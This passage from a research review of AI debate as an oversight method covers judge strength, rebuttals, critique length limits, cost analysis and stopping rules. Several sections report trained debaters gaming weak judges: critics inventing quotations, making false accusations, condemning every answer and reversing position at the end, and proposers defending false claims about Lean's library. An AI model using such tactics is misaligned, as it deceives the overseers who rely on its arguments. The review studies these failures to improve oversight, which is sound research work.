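Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems by itself, so it relied on the debate. With this judge, MCC was most stable under the protocol with a rebuttal, followed by the critique alone and then the answer alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

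Proposer accuracy was nearly the same with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. The researchers inferred that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. They presented these results as training curves, without the statistical estimates they gave for the main experiment, so the size of the rebuttal's benefit is uncertain.

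A rebuttal may have helped because it let the proposer correct the critic's false claims. When the weakened judge, which was easily swayed, saw only an answer and a critique, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and use bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections mostly concerned copying errors.

A rebuttal round let the proposer respond to the critic. In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about the equation xʸ = yˣ. The critic identified no error but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The critique was so vague that the judge might have accepted the solution without the reply, but the debate shows how a proposer can use a rebuttal to counter an unsupported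 criticism.

The debaters still behaved badly when a rebuttal was added, and the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse its opponent. But the judge's short evaluations dealt more with the mathematics than they did without a rebuttal. The researchers called this a tentative positive sign for additional turns, but said neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

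### Limits on what the critic can write

A critic with no length limit may learn to exploit the judge before it learns to find errors. In the preliminary runs where critics won almost every debate, they won by writing long arguments, which the judge preferred. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for speeches that ran over. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, critics were more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

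The limits prevent debaters from fully explaining some errors, which take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. Their positive results therefore apply to debates with short critiques, and may not extend to debates where both sides can argue at length.

The critic is rewarded only for votes against the proposer, which is part of the problem. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority.

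To test whether a truthful critic would do better, the researchers trained one with correct answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it progressed slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The critic could often tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but struggled to convey this to the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

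### Simulating training with many samples

Arcadia Alignment studied the same three protocols without updating any model. Its researchers imitated training with a nested form of best-of-N sampling. For each question, they generated:

1. 50 solutions
2. 50 critiques of each solution
3. 20 rebuttals to each critique

That makes about 52,500 texts per question, at a cost of around $500. At the end of each possible debate, a weak judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

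The calculation works backwards. It first scores each critique by how well the proposer's rebuttals answer it. It then scores each solution by how well it survives its critiques, and finally favours the solutions with the highest scores. At each stage, the researchers can choose how strongly to optimise. If N texts are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the probability that best-of-n selects the text ranked r is:

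(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and the top five together have a 65% chance. Raising n for the proposer while leaving the critic at n = 1 shows what happens when only the proposer learns to win.

The main experiments covered 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches. The researchers chose questions that it answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. The main judge was an open-weight Qwen model that had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first.

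| What the judge sees | Code | Grid puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | More wins, lower accuracy | Accuracy up about 20 points | Judge hacking |
| With a critique | Less hacking, higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | Less hacking, higher accuracy |
| With a critique and a rebuttal | Higher still | Higher still | More wins, lower accuracy |

The first row shows the effect of optimising the proposer against the judge alone. Each later row shows the change from the row above. Accuracy here means the proposer's accuracy, not the judge's.

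Longer debates also use more computation, which might explain the gains. In a test of this explanation, the proposer had a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on code and grid puzzles, but worse on Lean proofs.

The harm on Lean proofs could come from claims that the judge cannot check. The researchers instructed the proposer to defend its proof and never concede. If a critic correctly says that a proof uses a theorem missing from Lean's library, the proposer may insist that the theorem exists. A judge that doesn't know the library has to guess which of them to believe. The researchers did not establish this as the cause, but the proposer did win more often as its accuracy fell.

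The results for any one subject are fragile because there were so few questions, only ten of them about code. The general pattern held for several debaters and judges, and for another 30 questions that the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. On code, letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy when the judge saw only the answer but otherwise changed little. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, a rebuttal helped only after the researchers had turned off the judge's reasoning.

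### Whether the critic has to improve

In the original proposal for debate, both sides improve by playing against each other. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from this. Adding an ordinary critic often raised accuracy, but optimising the critic made almost no further difference. On code tasks with rebuttals, a stronger critic appeared to help slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm this.

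The average combines questions on which optimisation had different effects. On five of the ten programming problems, optimisation favoured critics that could calculate a counterexample. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample case. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length 1, but miscalculated the average as 6, which matched the formula. This left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique put the average at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The true average is 5, so the stronger critique was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong number. On another problem, even the strongest critics could not find a working counterexample, and optimising them lowered accuracy.

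A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on code with rebuttals. The unoptimised critic in the main results already benefited from averaging, because its score came from all 50 critiques. A training run that uses one critique per answer would have a much noisier signal.

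The 2026 training study suggests the opposite. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues paired the proposer with a critic that did not learn, and the results were no better than with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that best-of-N can only select from answers the original model would write, whereas training lets a proposer develop new habits and use them on every problem. A fixed critic may therefore cope with a best-of-N proposer but fail against a trained one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that its method cannot detect tricks that carry over from one question to another, and suggested that a better critic might matter once the proposer had learned to exploit an ordinary one.

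### Better answers from a worse judge

A proposer can improve even when the critic succeeds in fooling the judge. In another training experiment from 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested a short debate, with a proposal and a critique, and a longer one that added a rebuttal and a final speech from the critic. In both, the proposer became more accurate than when it trained against the judge alone, but less accurate than when it trained on correct answers.

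In the longer debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It first said that a solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge took longer to be persuaded, but the trend was similar.

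The proposer could still improve because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem and favoured those that won more votes, even if the judge rejected them all. Suppose a correct solution wins 80% of votes and a wrong one wins 50%, and a harsh critic cuts these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge then rejects both by majority vote, but training still favours the correct solution because it wins more votes than the wrong one.

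That protection disappears if critics attack correct answers more successfully than wrong ones. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to use the verdicts themselves, for instance to decide which solutions to release. The experiment's evidence is preliminary, since the main results come from one random seed and the researchers spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline.

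Kenton and colleagues noted that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and thought this was why the other team had limited the length of the model's reasoning. Kenton's team used harder problems and found that a critique kept the judge's verdicts reliable. But the experiments also differed in their models, judges, word limits and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

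### Do weaker judges need more rounds?

The gain from rebuttals with a weakened judge seems to conflict with the finding by Khan's team that their weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate in longer debates. But the two experiments used different kinds of weak judge and measured different things.

| Experiment | How the judge was weak | Debaters | Main measure | Effect of longer debates |
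|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Older model that could not read the story | Not trained | Accuracy of verdicts | Worse |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Smaller model with no private reasoning and a very short response | Trained | Judge MCC and proposer accuracy during training | Better |
| Arcadia Alignment | Open-weight model with a one-word verdict | Selected by best-of-N | Accuracy of selected solutions | Better on code and grids, worse on Lean |
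| Qwen training experiment | Much smaller model | Trained | Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy | Judge became much worse, proposer still improved |

If GPT-3.5-Turbo lost track of long debates, more text would only have made judging harder. The weakened Gemini judge was the same model as the standard judge but had no space to work through a problem. It may still have been able to understand a clear explanation from a stronger model. A "weak" judge can therefore be one that cannot use a debate well or one that has little else to rely on, and extra rounds should help only the second kind.

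The extra rounds also served different purposes. In Khan's debates, the judge already had an opening argument for each answer. In the mathematics experiment, the rebuttal was the proposer's only chance to answer a critic that had learned to bluff. Untrained critics have had no chance to learn which bluffs work on a particular judge, so a rebuttal has less to correct.

Who speaks last may matter as much as the number of speeches. The proposer spoke last in the mathematics debates, giving a rebuttal, and the judge's performance held up better. In the longer Qwen debates, the critic spoke last and used its final speech to reverse its position. No experiment has varied who speaks last while keeping the model, judge and length of debate the same.

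It is also unclear whether rebuttals worked by informing the judge or by changing what the models learned. Researchers could test this by taking debates from the model trained with rebuttals, removing the final speech and asking the weakened judge for a new verdict. If the verdicts got worse, the judge was using the rebuttals. If they stayed the same, the rebuttals would mainly have affected the answers and critiques the model learned to write.

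## How much of a debate to show the judge

The right length depends on the judge, the debaters and the task, so a developer has to measure it using finished debates on questions with known answers.

### Testing one transcript at several lengths

The test keeps each debate fixed and varies how much of it the judge reads:

1. Ask the judge for a verdict and a probability on the answer alone, then on the answer with the critique, then on each longer version. Use a fresh call each time, so that no verdict influences the next.
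2. For each added speech, count the verdicts that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
3. At each length, record accuracy, false acceptances (wrong answers that the judge accepts), the Brier score and the cost.

In a two-sided debate, each version should end after both debaters have spoken. Otherwise, one side gets an extra speech.

Elasky and colleagues came close to running this test. The table combines their error rates with their cost estimates, which cover the critique, the rebuttals and the judging but not the original answer.

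| Debater and judge | What the judge sees | Wrong verdicts | False acceptances | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Answer | 21.7% | 17.0% | $0.016 |
| | Answer and critique | 11.3% | 7.9% | $0.021 |
| | Full debate | 12.1% | 8.7% | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Answer | 24.2% | 13.3% | $0.06 |
| | Answer and critique | 9.2% | 9.2% | $0.13 |
| | Full debate | 8.3% | 8.3% | $0.49 |
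| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Answer | 37.0% | 16.0% | $0.43 |
| | Answer and critique | 20.0% | 19.2% | $0.76 |
| | Full debate | 19.3% | 18.5% | $1.55 |

The critique removed errors far more cheaply than the rebuttals did. It cost about 5 cents per error removed with the Qwen pair and about $2 with the Opus pair. Rebuttals cost $43 for one corrected verdict with the Gemini pair and $94 for a net gain of one with the Opus pair, and they added errors with the Qwen pair.

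The Opus results also show why false acceptances need their own column. The critique nearly halved the judge's errors, but only because the judge rejected fewer correct solutions. False acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A developer who used these verdicts as training rewards and looked only at accuracy would miss that increase.

The sample needs enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge accepts them. If a quarter of 300 answers are wrong and the judge accepts 30% of those 75, the standard error of that 30% is about 5 percentage points. It is also safer to choose the debate length on one half of the sample and measure its performance on the other half, because the best score among several lengths will be partly due to luck.

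Debaters who expect more rounds may save some arguments for later, so a debate cut short may differ from one they expected to be short. The developer should therefore confirm the result with debates written at the chosen length, and repeat the test if training changes the debaters. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from nearby points in their training run against each other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and the proposer for roughly the first 40%, so a test done while either was still improving would soon be out of date.

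### Checking the critic and the judge in advance

Elasky and colleagues recommend a check before using debate. The critic agrees or disagrees with each answer in a small labelled sample of the real task, and the judge assesses the same answers without a critique. If the critic's macro-F1 is no higher than the judge's, debate is unlikely to help. If it is higher, the developer reads some of the judge's verdicts on debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

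Error rates give a simple view of the first step:

| Debater and judge | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, answer alone | Judge's errors with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 22% | 37% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 20% | 17% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 24% | 25% | 23% |

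For debate to work, the critic has to be better than the judge at checking answers, and it is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them. All five debaters met that weaker condition, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but classifying 76% to 91% of proposed solutions correctly, and debate still failed for two of the pairs.

The second step takes more care, because a judge can look thorough without testing anything. In one grid puzzle, a consultant described its output as four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The Opus judge checked row after row against that description and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the description, but the judge never compared the two. On the grid puzzles, 89% to 100% of false acceptances involved a judge adopting the proposer's rule in this way. A check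 should therefore count only if it could have shown that the proposer was wrong.

For the large Qwen pair, the model calls for 200 questions would cost about $7. The same labels and most of the same calls could be used to measure directly whether the critique improves the verdicts, so the advance check is most useful for explaining why a critique fails to help. A poor critic needs better training or a stronger model, while a judge that ignores a good critic may need a different prompt. The rule is still a hypothesis that Elasky's team has not tested on new pairs.

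### What another 600 words must achieve

In a two-sided debate with 150 words per speech, the openings come to 300 words and three full rounds to 900. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for the extra 600. If that person's time costs $60 an hour, the later rounds cost $2.50 per question. They are worth reading if

gain in accuracy > extra cost / cost of a wrong verdict

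| Cost of a wrong verdict | Gain needed to justify $2.50 |
|---|---|
| $25 | 10 percentage points |
| $100 | 2.5 points |
| $1,000 | 0.25 points |

Someone who studies the arguments at half that speed needs twice the gain. The flat results from adding rounds are a good reason to show only the opening arguments when errors are cheap. But if an error costs $1,000, a gain of a quarter of a point would justify extra rounds, and no experiment on extra rounds was large enough to rule out a gain that small in general.

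A model judge reads 600 words for a fraction of a cent, so most of the cost comes from writing the speeches and reasoning about them. For the large Qwen pair, rebuttals added $0.038 per question, and the data are consistent with an accuracy gain of at most about 0.4 percentage points, so rebuttals could pay for themselves only if a wrong verdict cost more than about $9.50.

The calculation changes if the two kinds of error have different costs. With the small Qwen pair, rebuttals raised false acceptances by 3.8 points and lowered false rejections by 3.9, which left accuracy almost unchanged. If a false acceptance costs $10 and a false rejection costs $1, rebuttals add $0.38 of harm per question and prevent $0.04, before counting the $0.02 they cost to produce.

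The same reading time could also be split among more judges, since three people can read the openings in the time one person takes to read all three rounds. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, so a group of judges who vote after reading only the openings is worth including in the test.

### Stopping when the judge is confident

Showing the judge a fixed number of rounds wastes effort on easy questions. One alternative is to show another round only when the judge's confidence is below a threshold, such as 90%.

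An overconfident judge would stop too soon. Suppose that after reading the openings of 100 debates, a judge reports 95% confidence in 80 verdicts, of which 60 are right. The rule ends all 80 debates, so the judge never reads the rebuttals that might have corrected the other 20 verdicts. A well-calibrated judge would have reported 75% confidence in those 80 verdicts and kept reading. GPT-4-Turbo would be a poor judge to use with this rule, because it was often over 98% confident in verdicts that it reversed when the order of the answers was swapped.

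Testing the judge on debates of several lengths is a partial remedy, because it shows how often the judge is right at each level of stated confidence. If verdicts given with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, the developer can treat a stated 95% as 75%. But if the judge is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts, no confidence threshold will separate the two.

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, some human judges also stopped too soon. The researchers thought stronger rewards for correct verdicts would fix this fairly easily.

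Model judges can make the same choice. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the judge either continues the debate or votes, and must give a probability for each answer when it votes. Most controlled comparisons of stopping rules, however, come from multi-agent debate, where the models try to reach agreement.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a sequential test, which stops collecting evidence once the evidence is strong enough. After each round, a judge model scored the agreement between three models' answers from 0 to 1. Morandi used 40 labelled questions per task to estimate how likely each score was when the models had usefully converged and when they had not. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive rounds and stops the discussion when the product reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, or after eight rounds.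 In a worked example, a first-round score of 0.85 is 111 times as likely if the models have converged as if they have not, so the discussion ends after one round.

On grade-school mathematics, the rule stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds. It used about a quarter as many model calls as a fixed five rounds, and accuracy was 97.0% instead of 99.0%. On the MMLU exam questions, the judge's scores did not distinguish right agreed answers from wrong ones. Almost every discussion ran to the limit of eight rounds, using about twice as much compute as five rounds, with no clear change in accuracy. Because Morandi had calibrated the rule on labelled questions, the uninformative scores prolonged discussions instead of ending them early, which is safer than letting an overconfident judge stop them too soon.

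*Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained both to decide when to stop a debate and to give the final answer. With small Llama models as debaters, it scored 2 to 10 points higher on five benchmarks when it chose the stopping point than when it answered after a fixed three rounds. The fixed-length version may have been at a disadvantage, since the model had learned the two tasks together.

Agreement is another possible signal. One rule in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) stops the discussion once a majority of the models choose the same answer. In the version with a judge, the discussion ends without judging if all the models agree. Debaters with assigned roles never agree, but a critic with an open role can. The critic in the large Qwen pair agreed with 77% of solutions, and 9% of those were wrong. The Opus critic agreed with 79%, and 26% of those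 were wrong. Skipping rebuttals whenever the critic agrees would eliminate most of them, but the judge would still have to examine the answer, especially with the Opus critic.

A judge can stop early and still limit its chance of accepting a false claim if it relies on checks with known error rates. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person questions a single model and accepts its claim after enough passed checks. Each check must have a known limit on the chance that a false claim passes, whatever the model replies. Checking a randomly chosen requirement in a conference schedule meets this condition because it has a known chance of finding a conflict. A judge's general impression of a debate has no known limit of this kind. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, it passes five in a row at most about 3% of the time. But a true claim that passes each check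 98% of the time passes all five only about 90% of the time, so adding checks also means rejecting more true claims.

### How few bits a verifier can read

All of these rules have the judge read from the beginning. In theory, it can read far less by going straight to the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes/no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The transcript can be much longer than that.

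Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes f. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her result or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. Therefore

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit with about a million gates (2²⁰), Alice writes about a million bits and the verifier reads 23.

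The main theorem extends this idea to every problem that debate can efficiently decide:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here n is the length of the input in bits, and O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length. To show that these problems need so few bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the two sides hold an ordinary debate first. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to a faulty step. The verifier checks only that step.

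For any function that depends on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number however hard the problem is, but its upper bound can be higher. If the judge's computation takes n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so the honest one always finds the best move. For a circuit of manageable size, Bob only has to recompute each gate. On harder tasks, a real debater may be unable to find the faulty step, so the obfuscated arguments problem returns. The proof also requires the debaters to be able to write out the judge's reasoning as a known series of logical steps. They cannot do this for a person and could hardly do it for a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave limited debaters, opaque judges and tests with real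 models as open problems.

In this result, Bob names the faulty gate at the end of the debate, which is the part lost when a transcript is cut short. A developer could therefore also try showing the judge only the answer and the last disputed step. This would make sense only if the debaters narrow their disagreement as they go, which untrained models seldom do.

### Replies the judge may never read

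A long debate can be useful even if the judge reads little of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters can drop a round that the verifier would never read under any circumstances. But a verifier that reads 23 bits may read them from any of millions of places, depending on where Bob points. Alice has to get every gate right because the verifier might check any one of them.

Random reading could put similar pressure on language models in training. Suppose a misleading opening wins 60% of verdicts when the judge stops at the openings, but only 10% when the judge reads the replies. An honest opening wins 40% either way. If the judge reads the replies in a share q of debates, the misleading opening wins 60% − 50% × q, so the honest opening wins more often once q exceeds 40%. At that rate, the judge reads an average of 540 words per debate instead of 900. This works only if the debaters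 can't predict which debates the judge will read in full. The developer can choose those debates at random after the openings and have the models write replies only for them.

No published experiment appears to have tested this. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge read every rebuttal, and the judges in Arcadia Alignment's simulations also saw the whole debate. Elasky's team withheld rebuttals, but the debaters were untrained. The judge also assessed the same answers with and without the rebuttals, so any effect that the prospect of a rebuttal had on those answers would cancel out when the two versions are compared.

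The training study gives mixed hints about whether the prospect of a reply changes behaviour. With the weakened judge, the critic bluffed in much the same way whether or not a rebuttal followed, although the judge read the rebuttal whenever there was one. But the proposer's first answers were better in the runs with rebuttals. A direct test would add a third kind of run, in which the judge sees the rebuttal in only a random share of debates. If the proposer's accuracy and the judge's MCC were as good as when the judge reads every rebuttal, developers could train on long debates and have the judge read only some of the rebuttals.
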